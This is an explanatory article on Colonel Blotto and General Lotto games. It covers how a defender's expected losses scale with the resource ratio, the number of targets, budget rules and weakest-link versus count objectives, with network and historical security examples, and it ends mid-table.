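# Colonel Blotto games and the defense of many targets

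## The problem of covering many targets and the terms used to describe it

A Colonel Blotto game is a model of conflict in which two sides divide limited resources among several targets, and the result at each target depends on how much each side puts there. Mathematicians have studied such games since 1921. Economists, political scientists and engineers now use them to analyze election campaigns, drug research, coast guard patrols and network security, where putting more resources in one place leaves fewer for the others.

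Suppose a defender has 10 units of some resource, such as guards or hours of skilled work, and must protect 5 targets against an attacker with 3 units. If the defender puts two units on each target, the attacker can send all three to one target and take it. The defender loses that target despite having more than three times the attacker's resources, because eight of its units are protecting other targets.

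The damage from that loss depends on what the targets are. A defender who loses one of five warehouses still has the other four, but losing one of five stretches of a sea wall floods the town.

Let the defender's total resources be D, the attacker's be A, and the number of targets be n. The resource ratio D/A is about 3.3 in this case. The problem is to find how large this ratio must be for the defender to keep the same share of its targets as n grows, when the attacker is free to concentrate its resources. Depending on the assumptions, the required ratio may not rise at all or may rise in proportion to n.

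### Borel's game

The French mathematician Émile Borel set out the game in 1921. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) explains that each side divides a fixed budget among the targets without knowing how the other side has divided its own. Whoever puts more on a target wins it, and the overall payoff depends on the sum of the wins. The defender picks amounts x₁ to xₙ that add up to no more than its budget D, the attacker picks y₁ to yₙ that add up to no more than its budget A, and the defender holds target i when xᵢ is at least yᵢ. Giving ties to the defender is a convention, and it barely matters when forces are finely divisible, as Paarporn and Marden (2026) point out in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey for control engineers.

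Borel posed the game without solving it in general. His paper was also the first in game theory to describe pure and mixed strategies, according to Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*. The colonel came from *Caliban's Weekend Book* of 1924, where he had to capture as many forts as possible with a limited number of divisions, as Washburn recounts in *Blotto Games* (2014). In 1938 Borel and Jean Ville published a solution for three equally valuable targets and equal budgets. (Paarporn and Marden credit that solution to the 1921 paper, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues and *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (2021) date it to 1938.) Gross and Wagner (1950) solved the game for two targets with any budgets, and for more targets only with equal budgets, in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a RAND Corporation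 memorandum for the US Air Force. The game with unequal budgets and three or more targets remained unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved it for equally valuable targets.

### Why a fixed plan fails

Any fixed division of 10 units over five targets leaves at least one target with two units or fewer, because putting three on each would require 15. An attacker who knows the division can always find that target. An uneven division can do worse than an even one. If the defender posts 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, three targets are safe, but the attacker takes the other two by sending two units to the target with one defender and one unit to the empty target.

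The defender would face the same trouble with other numbers too. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show this for two players with equal budgets and more than two equal targets. If Alice commits to a fixed plan, Bob abandons one target where she has placed something, spreads the force he saves over the rest, and narrowly wins all of them. But then Alice would do better by copying Bob's plan, which would give her half the total, so no pair of fixed plans is stable.

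The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among allocations at random. In a retrospective essay, *Game theory, duality, economic growth* (2009, first published in French in 1983), Ville compared a player's options to a library of instruction manuals. An opponent who knows which manual is in use has an easier time, so the player draws one at random and, in Ville's view, shows skill by choosing the probabilities well.

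In the 10-against-3 case, one can work out those probabilities by hand if both sides must use whole units, ties go to the defender, and each target counts separately. The defender tosses a coin. On heads it divides its units into amounts of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1; on tails, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. It then assigns the five amounts to the five targets at random. The attacker may know all of this except the result of the toss and which target received which amount.

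| Attack | Average targets lost, heads | Average targets lost, tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units on one target | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 units on one, 1 on another | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 unit on each of three | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With the same number of units, randomizing limits the average loss from any attack to half a target, compared with a whole target under the even spread.

The attacker has a matching guarantee. Half the time it sends three units to a random target, and the other half it sends two units to one random target and one unit to another. A target defended by x units, up to three, then falls with probability (3 − x)/10. Across five targets with 10 units in all, these probabilities add up to (15 − 10)/10, so the attacker takes half a target on average. The defender does worse if it puts more than three units on any target.

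These two plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its plan while the other keeps its own. Each side can also guarantee the half target whatever the other does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are always equal in games where one side's gain is the other's loss and the options are finite.

Finely divisible forces make the problem much harder, because even a tiny force can take an empty target. Gross and Wagner found a geometric method for three hills and equal budgets. Blotto draws a triangle whose side lengths match the values of the hills, inscribes a circle in it and raises a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a random point on the hemisphere and drops it straight down into the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners form three smaller triangles, and he divides his force in proportion to their areas. When the hills are equally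 valuable, the amount each receives is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and two-thirds of his budget, and the three amounts always add up to the budget.

### The choices that change the answer

The sea wall and the warehouses differ in their objective. Under a count objective, a side's result is the number or total value of the targets it holds. Under a weakest-link objective, the defender succeeds only if every target holds, so the attacker needs to take only one. Kovenock and Roberson use "count objective" more broadly, for any payoff that depends on the total value won, and treat the weakest link as the extreme case in which a side must win all n. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) compares a similar pair of objectives, the sum of the battlefield results and their minimum. It also includes a one-sided version for security problems, in which only the defender has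 forces to place.

The two objectives give very different results even in the small case. With the coin-toss plan, the defender holds at least 4.5 of its 5 targets on average, or 90 percent. Under the weakest-link objective, the same plan fails half the time against an attacker who sends everything to one target. A different mixture would lower the attacker's chance of success a little, but never below 40 percent, because the defender's 10 units can match a three-unit strike at no more than three of the five targets.

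So far the larger force at a target has been certain to win. The papers call this winner-take-all rule the auction rule. The main alternative is the lottery rule, under which a side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the resources both sides placed there, so three attackers against two defenders win 60 percent of the time. Kovenock and Roberson observe that the added noise softens the competition, and that under the lottery rule a fixed allocation can usually be an equilibrium, though they note exceptions. The case for randomizing therefore depends partly on the winner-take-all rule. Many real defenses probably fall somewhere between the two rules.

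Budgets also come in two kinds. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, define the Blotto game by a hard budget, which no allocation may exceed. In the related General Lotto game, the budget need only hold on average over a side's random choices. An attacker with an average budget of 3 could send 6 units half the time and none the other half, so a three-unit guard would no longer be safe. Theorists like the average budget because it lets them solve each target separately, without the joint constraint that Gross and Wagner's hemisphere had to satisfy. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider it a good approximation to the hard budget when there are many targets, but a rather poor one when there are few.

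The coin-toss plan still works if the attacker knows the probabilities, but not if the attacker sees the result of the draw before striking. An attacker who sees the result always takes two targets when the allocation is 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, and one when it is 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. A defender whose allocation is visible would do better to go back to two units on every target and accept losing one target.

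Borel's game also fixes every unit in place before the attack. Many defenders can hold some resources in reserve and send them where the attack comes. If a reserve of three units could see the attack and always arrive in time, it would match any attack in the example, however many targets there were. Real reserves take time to move, which may reduce this advantage.

### What each kind of evidence can show

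A proof gives a complete solution, but only for the game it covers. Gross and Wagner's solution for three hills requires equal budgets, so it doesn't apply when a defender has 10 units and an attacker has 3. The algorithm of Perchet and colleagues handles targets of different values and sides of different strength, but their results still leave out some games in which one side is much stronger, as a well-funded defender hopes to be.

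Paarporn and Marden argue that once a real allocation problem fits the framework, decision-makers can use solutions with guaranteed performance. But it can be unclear how a problem fits. In one of their examples, an operator has fifteen intrusion sensors to monitor twenty-five industrial control loops. Which theorem applies depends on whether losing one loop would slightly reduce the plant's output or shut the plant down, and that can't be determined from the theory itself.

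In laboratory experiments, the experimenter fixes the budgets, the objective and the rule that decides the outcome at each target, then records what the players do. The results can show whether people randomize well, or concentrate their resources when an equilibrium calls for it, but not whether a power grid or a computer network follows the rules of the game.

Field records, such as those from patrol schedules or from AI systems attacking and defending software, involve real attackers and real losses, but they do not test the theory or the behavior cleanly. Outsiders seldom know D or A, defenders change several things at once, and an attack that never happened leaves no record. A quiet year may mean that the defender allocated well or that nobody tried. Experts who argue about AI systems defending infrastructure against other AI systems must rely on all of this evidence, and their arguments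 are only as good as the match between the game they assume and the system they describe.

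## Theory: when each target counts separately

In 2006, Brian Roberson solved the count-objective game for three or more equally valuable targets, under hard budgets and the winner-take-all rule. Over a wide range of resource ratios, the share of targets the defender loses depends only on the ratio, not on the number of targets.

### The equilibrium strategies

Suppose the defender has 20 units, the attacker has 10, and there are 10 targets. The defender has an average of two units per target. In equilibrium, it randomizes the amount at each target so that every amount from zero to four is equally likely. The attacker leaves each target alone half the time. When it does attack, it also sends a random amount between zero and four.

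Kovenock and Roberson give the general form. The stronger side draws its force at each target uniformly from 0 to 2D/n, which is twice its average. The weaker side sends nothing to a target with probability 1 − A/D, and otherwise draws from the same range. They call the weaker side's strategy "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger side's "stochastic complete coverage", because the stronger side puts something on every target, though sometimes very little. These strategies apply when A/D is above 2/n, meaning the defender has less than n/2 times the attacker's resources.

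The defender's expected loss follows directly. On average the attacker goes after a share A/D of the targets. At those targets both sides draw from the same range, so the attacker wins half of them. The share lost is therefore

A/D × 1/2 = A/(2D).

The average share of targets lost does not depend on the number of targets. A defender with twice the attacker's resources loses a quarter of its targets on average, such as 2.5 out of 10 or 250 out of 1,000.

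The random amounts still have to add up to the budget every time, and ensuring this was the hard part of the proof. Roberson's doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game with applications*, separated the problem into the distribution of force at each target and the joint plan that ties those distributions together.

A joint plan for the example is fairly simple. The defender groups its ten targets into five pairs and gives each pair four units, with a random amount going to one target and the remainder to the other. Every target then gets an amount between zero and four, all equally likely, and the total is always 20. The attacker can pick five targets at random and split four units between two of them in the same way. It divides its other six units among the remaining three with Gross and Wagner's hemisphere, so those amounts also fall between zero and four. (*Two notes on the blotto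 game* describes a simpler method for three targets.)

### Why each strategy answers the other

Against the defender's strategy, an attack with y units takes a target with probability y/4, as long as y is no more than four. Within that limit, each unit wins the attacker a quarter of a target on average. Ten units therefore take 2.5 targets on average whether the attacker sends one to each of ten targets or four to each of two targets and two to a third.

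Sending all ten units to one target takes only that target, and six of the ten achieve nothing because the defender never has more than four units there. In the earlier example of 10 units against 3, concentration worked because the attacker knew that every target had exactly two guards. Here the attacker can't know how many guards it will face, and extra concentration has no advantage.

The defender is in a similar position. Any positive force, however small, holds a target that the attacker leaves alone, which happens half the time. Beyond that, each unit adds one-eighth to the chance of holding a target, up to four units. The defender's 20 units hold 5 + 20/8 = 7.5 targets on average, however it divides them, provided that it leaves no target empty and puts no more than four units on any of them. In general, x units hold a target with probability

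(1 − A/D) + (A/D) × nx/(2D).

Both sides randomize carefully, even though neither side's choices change its own average result, because each side's randomness makes the other side indifferent. If the defender regularly put less on some targets, the attacker would shift its forces there.

The attacker does not benefit from learning which targets are paired. Roberson and Kvasov (2010), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, note that a player's expected payoff depends on the opponent's distribution at each separate target, not on how the amounts at different targets are correlated. This applies only when the objective adds up results target by target.

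The result also concerns only the average number of targets taken. Against the paired defense, an attacker who sends one unit to every target may take anywhere from zero to five targets, while one who sends four, four and two takes either two or three. Both average 2.5, but the difference matters a great deal to a defender who could not survive losing five targets.

### From partial to complete coverage

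If the attacker has A units and there are n targets, a defender with nA units can put A on every target and match any attack. When ties go to the defender, it loses nothing and doesn't need to randomize. This takes 10 times the attacker's resources for ten targets and 1,000 times for 1,000 targets.

The formula A/(2D) stops applying at D = nA/2, halfway to that threshold. Both sides draw from a range that tops out at 2D/n, which equals A at this point. If the defender has any more, the attacker can no longer follow the same strategy, because it cannot send more than its whole budget, A, to one target.

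The attacker can then do no better than choose two targets at random and split its whole force between them. The defender puts the full A units on some targets, which makes them safe, and random smaller amounts on the rest. *Errata* (Roberson 2010), a short correction to the 2006 paper, gives the attacker's share in this range as 2/n − 2D/(n²A). Multiplying by n gives the average number of targets lost, 2 − 2D/(nA). With ten targets, the defender loses an average of one target at a D/A ratio of 5, 0.6 at a ratio of 7 and 0.2 at a ratio of 9.

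Once the ratio passes n − 1, extra resources don't always help the defender. Paarporn and Marden note that the payoff stays flat over stretches of this range and jumps between them. For example, with ten targets and a ratio between 9.5 and 10, the defender can fully cover nine targets but not the tenth. It leaves a random target short, and the attacker has a one in ten chance of guessing which. The average loss stays at 0.1 until the ratio reaches 10, when it drops to zero.

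The earlier example of 10 units against 3 over five targets also falls between partial and complete coverage. Its ratio is about 3.3, above n/2 but below n − 1, so the defender loses two-thirds of a target on average when forces are finely divisible. The loss was only half a target when both sides had to use whole units, because an attacker then needs three units to beat two guards instead of slightly more than two.

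When resources come in whole units, Hart's *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (2008) gives optimal strategies for equal budgets, and *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) covers unequal ones. The restriction to whole units matters for a defender with a dozen patrol boats, but probably not for one with thousands of hours of staff time.

### A steady share can be a growing number

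If both sides' resources stay the same, the defender loses a fixed share of the targets on average, so the expected number lost, nA/(2D), grows in proportion to n. The table gives this number for hard budgets, or zero once the defender can cover every target.

| Resource ratio D/A | Average lost out of 10 | Average lost out of 100 | Average lost out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
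| 2 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defender with ten times the attacker's resources is completely safe when there are ten targets, but loses 50 on average when there are 1,000. To keep the expected loss below one target, the defender needs more than nA/2, which is 500 times the attacker's resources for 1,000 targets. This is half of what complete coverage requires, and it also grows in proportion to the number of targets.

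Whether the share or the number of targets lost matters more depends on the damage each loss does. An insurer covering 1,000 similar warehouses might price a 5 percent loss into its premiums. For someone guarding 1,000 stores of explosives, 50 thefts would be a disaster even though 95 percent of the stores were safe. The count objective can describe both cases, since each target contributes separately to the total harm, but a constant share of losses would not reassure the second defender much.

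The growth in losses also depends on new targets bringing no new resources. Suppose every warehouse pays for two guards, who join a common pool, while the attacker still has ten units. With ten warehouses, the defender has 20 units and an expected loss of 2.5 warehouses. The expected loss is still 2.5 with a thousand warehouses, because the defender then has 2,000 units. This is consistent with the table, since the ratio of defender to attacker units has risen from 2 to 200. A growing number of targets is therefore mainly a problem when the defender's budget doesn't grow with it, or when the attacker's budget grows too.

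### Budgets that hold only on average

The General Lotto game is the same as the Colonel Blotto game, except that each side has to stay within its budget only on average. If the defender's resources D are at least equal to the attacker's resources A, the defender holds a share 1 − A/(2D) of the targets in equilibrium. If D is smaller than A, the share is D/(2A), so a defender with half the attacker's resources still keeps a quarter of the targets. Both shares depend only on the ratio of D to A. When targets differ in value, the formulas give the defender's share of the total value, provided both sides agree on what each target is worth.

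The game is easier to solve because each side can draw the amount for each target separately, as long as the total fits its budget on average. In *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015), each side acts as if every unit had a fixed price, set by what that unit could win elsewhere. Each target then becomes an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay what they bid and the higher bidder wins. Economists had already worked out the equilibrium of that auction.

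For equally valuable targets, the average-budget and hard-budget results are the same whenever D is no more than nA/2. Any fixed ratio D/A meets this condition once n is large enough. At a ratio of 7, for example, the results differ with ten targets but match with fourteen or more.

Paarporn and Marden suggest that the average-budget game becomes an accurate approximation at roughly ten targets, but more are needed when the defender is very strong. With ten targets and a resource ratio of 9, the average-budget formula gives an expected loss of 0.56 targets, nearly three times the hard-budget figure of 0.2. A safer rule is that the number of targets, n, should be at least twice the resource ratio.

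At a ratio of 10, whether the defender can prevent all losses depends on whether budgets are hard or average. An attacker with a hard budget takes no targets. An attacker with an average budget sends nothing to each target 90 percent of the time, but it may send as much as 2A when it does attack, and it takes half a target on average. Under average budgets, the defender's expected loss stays above zero at any finite advantage.

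A defender who plans to cover every target needs to know whether the attacker's budget is a firm limit or only an average. A criminal group that saves money through quiet months to pay for one large operation may fit the average-budget model better, even if its yearly spending never exceeds a fixed sum.

### When unspent resources keep their value

In both games so far, a side gains nothing by leaving resources unused. That assumption suits guards who have no other work, but money can usually be spent on something else. In 2007, Dmitriy Kvasov introduced a version in which players keep the value of whatever they don't spend, and he solved it for equal budgets. Roberson and Kvasov extended the solution to unequal budgets.

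When the targets are valuable enough compared with the budgets, both sides spend everything and use the same strategies as before. When the targets are worth less, the stronger side leaves part of its budget unspent. When they are worth less still, neither side uses its whole budget, and together they spend on average as much as the targets are worth.

Suppose each of ten targets is worth 20 units to either side, and the attacker has 10 units. The defender's equilibrium spending never rises above about 32 units, even if it has 1,000. At that level, the defender loses about 1.6 targets on average. It could hold all ten by spending 100 units, but the extra 68 units would save targets worth only about 32.

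With n targets worth v each, the defender in this middle case spends √(nvA/2) and loses √(nA/(2v)) targets on average. Both figures grow with the square root of n. Against the same attacker, a defender with 1,000 such targets would spend about 316 units and lose about 16 targets. Both figures are ten times what they would be with 10 targets, but the share of targets lost falls from 16 percent to 1.6 percent.

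In this version, complete coverage is not an equilibrium, even when the defender can easily afford it. Suppose the attacker has only 2 units, so the defender could cover all ten targets with 20. In the equilibrium that Roberson and Kvasov construct, the defender on average spends 19 units and loses one-twentieth of a target. If it always spent the full 20, the attacker would do best to keep its 2 units and not attack. The defender would then be paying for guards with nothing to do, and would want to cut them. In equilibrium, the defender therefore has to leave occasional gaps that make attacking worthwhile, and the attacker has to strike occasionally, or the guards would not be worth their cost.

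## Theory: when the loss of one target is the loss of all

On 12 October 1984, an IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Margaret Thatcher and her ministers were staying for the Conservative Party conference. The Home Secretary told Parliament that its purpose was to kill most of the Cabinet (Hansard, 1984). Thatcher survived, and the IRA then sent her a message: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always" (Irish Examiner, *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*).

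In *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) cite the message as an example of the weakest-link objective, under which the defender succeeds only if every target holds. The term comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who imagined a circular island where different people build different stretches of the dike. The lowest stretch determines how high a flood the island can survive.

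The IRA was talking about repeated attempts over time, while the models in this section have many targets and a single round. In both cases the defender loses after one failure, and the models show how much that disadvantages the defender.

### Matching the attacker everywhere

Paarporn and Marden give the probability that the defender holds all n targets under average budgets and the winner-take-all rule:

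- D/(2nA) if D is less than nA
- 1 − nA/(2D) if D is at least nA

These are the General Lotto formulas for the count objective, with nA in place of A. Having to hold every target is as bad for the defender as facing an attacker with n times the budget under the count objective.

Suppose there are ten targets, the attacker has resources A, and the defender has 50A. The defender draws one random amount between 0 and 10A and puts that amount on every target, which averages 5A per target, or 50A in total. The attacker does nothing 80 percent of the time. Otherwise it picks one target at random and sends a random amount between 0 and 10A there, so it uses A on average. Both sides draw from the same range, so half of the attacks succeed, and the defender loses the system 10 percent of the time.

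The attacker does better to send its whole force to one target, because attacking a second would gain nothing. If the defender has 3A on every target, an attacker with 4A wins by sending it all to one target but loses at both if it splits it evenly between two.

A weaker defender, with ten targets and only five times the attacker's resources, leaves all ten targets empty half the time. The other half, it picks one random amount between 0 and 2A and puts that amount on every target. It holds the system 25 percent of the time overall. The defender guards all the targets or none because guarding nine is worth nothing if the attacker takes the tenth. If each target were empty half the time independently of the others, the defender would guard all ten only once in 1,024 rounds on average, so an attacker could send a tiny force to every target and almost always win.

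The next table shows the resource ratio D/A that the defender needs to hold every target with probability s. When s is at least one half, the ratio is n/(2(1 − s)).

| Number of targets | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Under the count objective, a ratio of 5 is enough to hold 90 percent of the targets on average, whether there are ten or a thousand. Under the weakest-link objective, a 90 percent chance of holding every target requires a ratio of 5n, where n is the number of targets. A defender with a ratio of 10 holds every target half the time when there are ten, 5 percent of the time when there are a hundred, and 0.5 percent of the time when there are a thousand.

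The attacker concentrates on one target because of the winner-take-all rule, and in a laboratory test of that version most attacks did fall on a single target. Under the lottery rule, the attacker does best to attack every target at once. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) extends the average-budget game to several types of resource. To find an upper limit on the defender's success, it considers an attacker who puts everything into one randomly chosen type of attack.

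### Certainty under a hard budget

If the attacker can never send more than A, a defender with nA can put A on each of the n targets and be certain of holding them all. If the budgets only have to be met on average, the same resources give the defender only a 50 percent chance of doing so.

The difference comes from the attacker's freedom to save in some rounds and spend more in others. Suppose the defender always puts A on every target. An attacker whose budget only has to hold on average can send slightly more than A to one target in almost every round and almost always win. The defender has to randomize between 0 and 2A to bring its chance of winning back to one half.

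Under the count objective, the two kinds of budget give the same result once there are enough targets for a given ratio. When losing one target means losing all, the results differ however many targets there are, because the ratio the defender needs rises with the number of targets. The difference is also large just below full coverage. With ten targets and a ratio of 9.5, a defender facing a hard budget leaves only one random target short and holds everything 90 percent of the time. With average budgets on both sides, the defender holds everything 47.5 percent of the time.

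### When the attacker can choose to stay home

So far both sides have had resources with no other use. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, let each side decide how much to spend. The defender values keeping the whole system at v_D, the attacker values breaking it at v_A, and each side pays for whatever it uses. The result depends on

v_D/(n × v_A),

which they call the defender's normalized relative strength. If it is above one, the attacker stays away with probability

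1 − n × v_A/v_D.

Suppose a system with ten targets is worth $50 million to the defender, and breaking it is worth $1 million to the attacker. The attacker stays away 80 percent of the time. When it does strike, it spends a random amount of up to $1 million on one target, and it succeeds half the time. The defender picks one random amount, also up to $1million, and spends that amount on every target, for an average total of $5 million. The attacker spends $100,000 on average, counting the times it stays away.

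The defender outspends the attacker 50 to 1, the same ratio as their valuations, and holds the system 90 percent of the time. This matches the average-budget result for ten targets and a resource ratio of 50, except that the valuations now in effect determine the budgets.

More targets weaken deterrence. With the same valuations and 20 targets, the attacker stays away 60 percent of the time. With 50 targets, it always attacks and wins half the time. The defender then spends as much as it expects to gain from keeping the system. With 100 targets, the defender leaves the whole system unguarded half the time, and attacks succeed 75 percent of the time.

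To deter attacks, the defender spends just enough that an attacker can expect no net gain, though an attack could still succeed. The attacker then strikes rarely enough that more defense isn't worth buying. Raising the attacker's costs has the same effect as shrinking its prize. If each unit of attacking force cost twice as much in the ten-target example, the attacker would stay away 90 percent of the time, and the defender could halve its spending.

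The condition is hard to meet when both sides want the same asset. If a thief values a stolen asset as much as its owner does, v_D equals v_A, and the relative strength is 1/n. With two or more targets this is below one, so the thief always attacks. Deterrence works best when the defender has far more to lose than the attacker has to gain, as with a vandal who could shut down a water system. It would probably work badly against a group that values the damage for its own sake.

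Arce and his coauthors check whether these results still hold when a terrorist group can use suicide attackers as well as conventional attacks. Suicide attackers come in whole numbers but do more damage for their cost. The group still attacks at most one target and may not attack at all. It never relies entirely on suicide attacks, though it uses them more often as their total cost, including recruiting and training, falls.

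### When the attacker must win every copy

Suppose instead that a system keeps working as long as any one of its n targets survives, like a record stored in ten places. The attacker now has to win at every target, so the attacker and defender swap roles in the formula. If A is less than nD, the attacker succeeds with probability A/(2nD).

With equal resources, an attacker who must destroy all ten copies of a target has a 5 percent chance of success. The defender guards one copy, chosen at random, and the attacker must beat that guard without knowing where it is. The attacker needs ten times the defender's resources for an even chance and 50 times for a 90 percent chance. If the defender instead had to hold all ten targets, it would succeed only 5 percent of the time with equal resources.

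This advantage exists only if the attacker must defeat each copy separately. Ten copies behind one password are closer to one target than to ten. The attacker must also be unaware of which copy is guarded, or it could concentrate its force there and use very little on the other nine.

### Systems that are partly redundant

Most systems have some parts that must hold and others with backups. For such systems, Kovenock and Roberson replace n, the number of targets, with an effective number. A target that must hold on its own counts as one, and a group of k targets of which at least one must survive counts as 1/k.

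One of their examples has 16 targets: six that must all hold, and two groups of five that back each other up. The effective number is 6 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 6.4. Doubling the size of both groups would add ten targets and lower the effective number only to 6.2. Giving each of the first six targets one backup would add six targets and lower it to 3.4. The defender therefore gains much more from spending on backups where there are none yet.

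The same method covers a defender who must keep one route open between two places. Paarporn and Marden describe a network with three routes and four points on each. The attacker must capture at least one point on every route to block them all. If the routes share no points, the effective number is the length of a route divided by the number of routes, or 4/3, so the defender does better with more routes or shorter ones. With equal resources and average budgets, the defender keeps a route open 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if there were only one route and 50 percent if there were four.

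In other networks, the defender needs every surviving point to be able to reach every other. In *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) identify the minimal sets of points whose removal would split the network. They weight each set by one divided by its size, because the attacker has to take every point in it. In one of their networks, losing either of two points splits the network, as does losing all three points in a separate group. When the attacker strikes, it targets each single point 43 percent of the time and the group of three 14 percent of the time. The defender protects both single points and one random member of the group, which is enough to keep the network connected.

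The shape of a network can therefore matter more than its size. In a line of ten points, losing any of the eight inner points splits the network, so the effective number is eight. Joining the two ends makes a ring, which splits only if the attacker takes two points that aren't neighbors, and the effective number falls to five. In a star, one hub connects to every other point and only its loss splits the network, so the effective number is one, however many points surround the hub. These results cover rings and networks whose splitting sets don't overlap. Other networks may each need a separate solution.

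A star looks less secure if the defender cares about each connection. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) counts the surviving links, where a link survives only if both of its ends do. In its first example, each side has six units, allocations are fixed and the attacker wins ties. The attacker can then destroy every link in a six-point star by sending all six units to the hub, but can be sure of destroying only two of the six links in a ring.

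Under average budgets, this difference disappears. The defender keeps a share 1 − A/D of the links if D is at least 2A, and D/(4A) otherwise. These shares are the same for stars, lines and other trees, and for rings with an even number of points, whatever their size. The defender draws a random total and divides it in proportion to the number of links each point has, so the hub of a star gets half. The formulas apply exactly to any network whose points can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. In all other networks the defender can guarantee at least as much.

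These are the weakest-link formulas with n equal to 2. The defender needs a ratio of 10 to keep 90 percent of the links, whether the network has ten points or ten thousand. The ratio depends on how many targets must survive together for something of value to survive, which here is two.

The table gives the ratio needed for 90 percent success in several systems, all under average budgets and the winner-take-all rule. Success means the share that survives in the rows for separate targets and links, and the chance that the whole system works in the other rows.

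| System | Effective number of targets | Ratio D/A for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies, one must survive | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Separate targets, any number | 1 | 5 |
| Star that must stay connected | 1 | 5 |
| Three routes of four points, one must stay open | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Links that need both ends, any even-sized ring | 2 | 10 |
| Ring of ten that must stay connected | 5 | 25 |
| Line of ten that must stay connected | 8 | 40 |
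| Ten targets that must all hold | 10 | 50 |

Losing one target can also do damage beyond that target without destroying the whole system. In *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017), the value of a connected group grows faster than its size. In their example, a group's value is the square of its size, so a star with a hub and three outer points is worth 16. Losing an outer point leaves a connected group of three, worth 9. Losing the hub leaves three isolated points, worth 3 in total. In this model, a protected point is completely safe, and the attacker sees which points are protected.

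Suppose protecting a point costs 3.5. If attacking a point costs less than 1, the defender protects all four. If it costs between 1 and 5, the defender protects none, because the attacker would destroy outer points even if the hub were protected. At a cost between 5 and 13, the defender protects only the hub, and above 13 no attack is worthwhile. Raising the cost of an attack can therefore increase or decrease the number of points the defender protects.

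Dziubiński and Goyal also consider the case where each point's owner pays for its protection, as when airports choose their own security checks. Protecting one critical point does little good if another is left open, so each owner's decision depends on what the others do. Leaving these decisions to individual owners can cause a very large total loss.

### Which real systems are all-or-nothing

In airline security, the number of targets depends on whether the defender is protecting one flight or a whole fleet. Arce and his coauthors point to the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. On the account they cite, the bomb was in a bag first screened in Malta. That aircraft's safety depended on every airport that could put a bag on it, so the weakest-link objective fits a single flight well. The effective number of targets for a flight is then the number of places where a bag can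 enter, which may be far smaller than the number of airports in the world. An airline's whole fleet is closer to the count objective, since the loss of one aircraft doesn't bring down the others.

Power grids are harder to classify. Paarporn and Marden use them as an example of interdependence, because the failure of a critical line can cause failures elsewhere. But a grid with spare capacity can often lose a line and keep running, and some models of infrastructure assume that a successful attack only reduces service. Whether a grid belongs near the top or the bottom of the table depends on how much spare capacity it has where it is attacked, which can change between a mild day and a heatwave.

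A government's objective may depend on voters. Arce and his coauthors argue that the public often judges a counterterrorism policy by whether it stops every attack. The Spanish government was expected to win the 2004 election until bombs exploded on trains in Madrid three days before the vote, and many observers attribute its defeat to the attack. But even if a government loses office after one attack, the country's other railways remain, and spending as if they had been lost too would leave less for protecting them.

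The Brighton bombing doesn't fit the strict weakest-link objective either. The IRA got a bomb into the hotel 24 days before it went off, so the defense of that target had already failed. The explosion killed people but no Cabinet members, and the conference resumed at 9:30 the same morning. To achieve its aim, the IRA needed both a bomb in the hotel and the prime minister in a part of the building where the blast would kill her.

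The same targets can fall at opposite ends of the table, depending on what the attacker wants. If a company keeps ten copies of a file, an attacker who wants to destroy the file has to reach all ten, while one who wants to read it needs only one. When the attacker and the company have equal resources, the attacker succeeds 5 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second.

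## Theory: targets of unequal value

Most defenders have a few targets that matter far more than the rest. A country might have one large water system in its capital and hundreds of small ones, each serving a single town. If it spreads its guards evenly across these systems, most of them will protect small ones that an attacker would probably ignore.

### Leveling the expected loss

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) studies how a defender should divide its resources against a terrorist group that will respond to its choice. In the simplest case, resources spent at one site protect only that site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) uses a similar model in which the attacker strikes a single location. An earlier summary with the same title (Bier, 2005) suggests that one attack might use up the attacker's resources or expose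 it. In the 2007 model, the attacker sees the defenses before choosing where to strike, which usually benefits the defender.

An attacker choosing a target weighs its value against the chance of taking it. Suppose the attacker has 1 unit, the defender has 5.5, and three targets are worth 10, 5 and 1 to both sides. Under the lottery rule, an attack with the full unit on a target guarded by x units succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x). The defender's expected loss from the attack is the target's value times that probability.

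| Value of target | Guards, even split | Expected loss if attacked | Guards, best defense | Expected loss if attacked |
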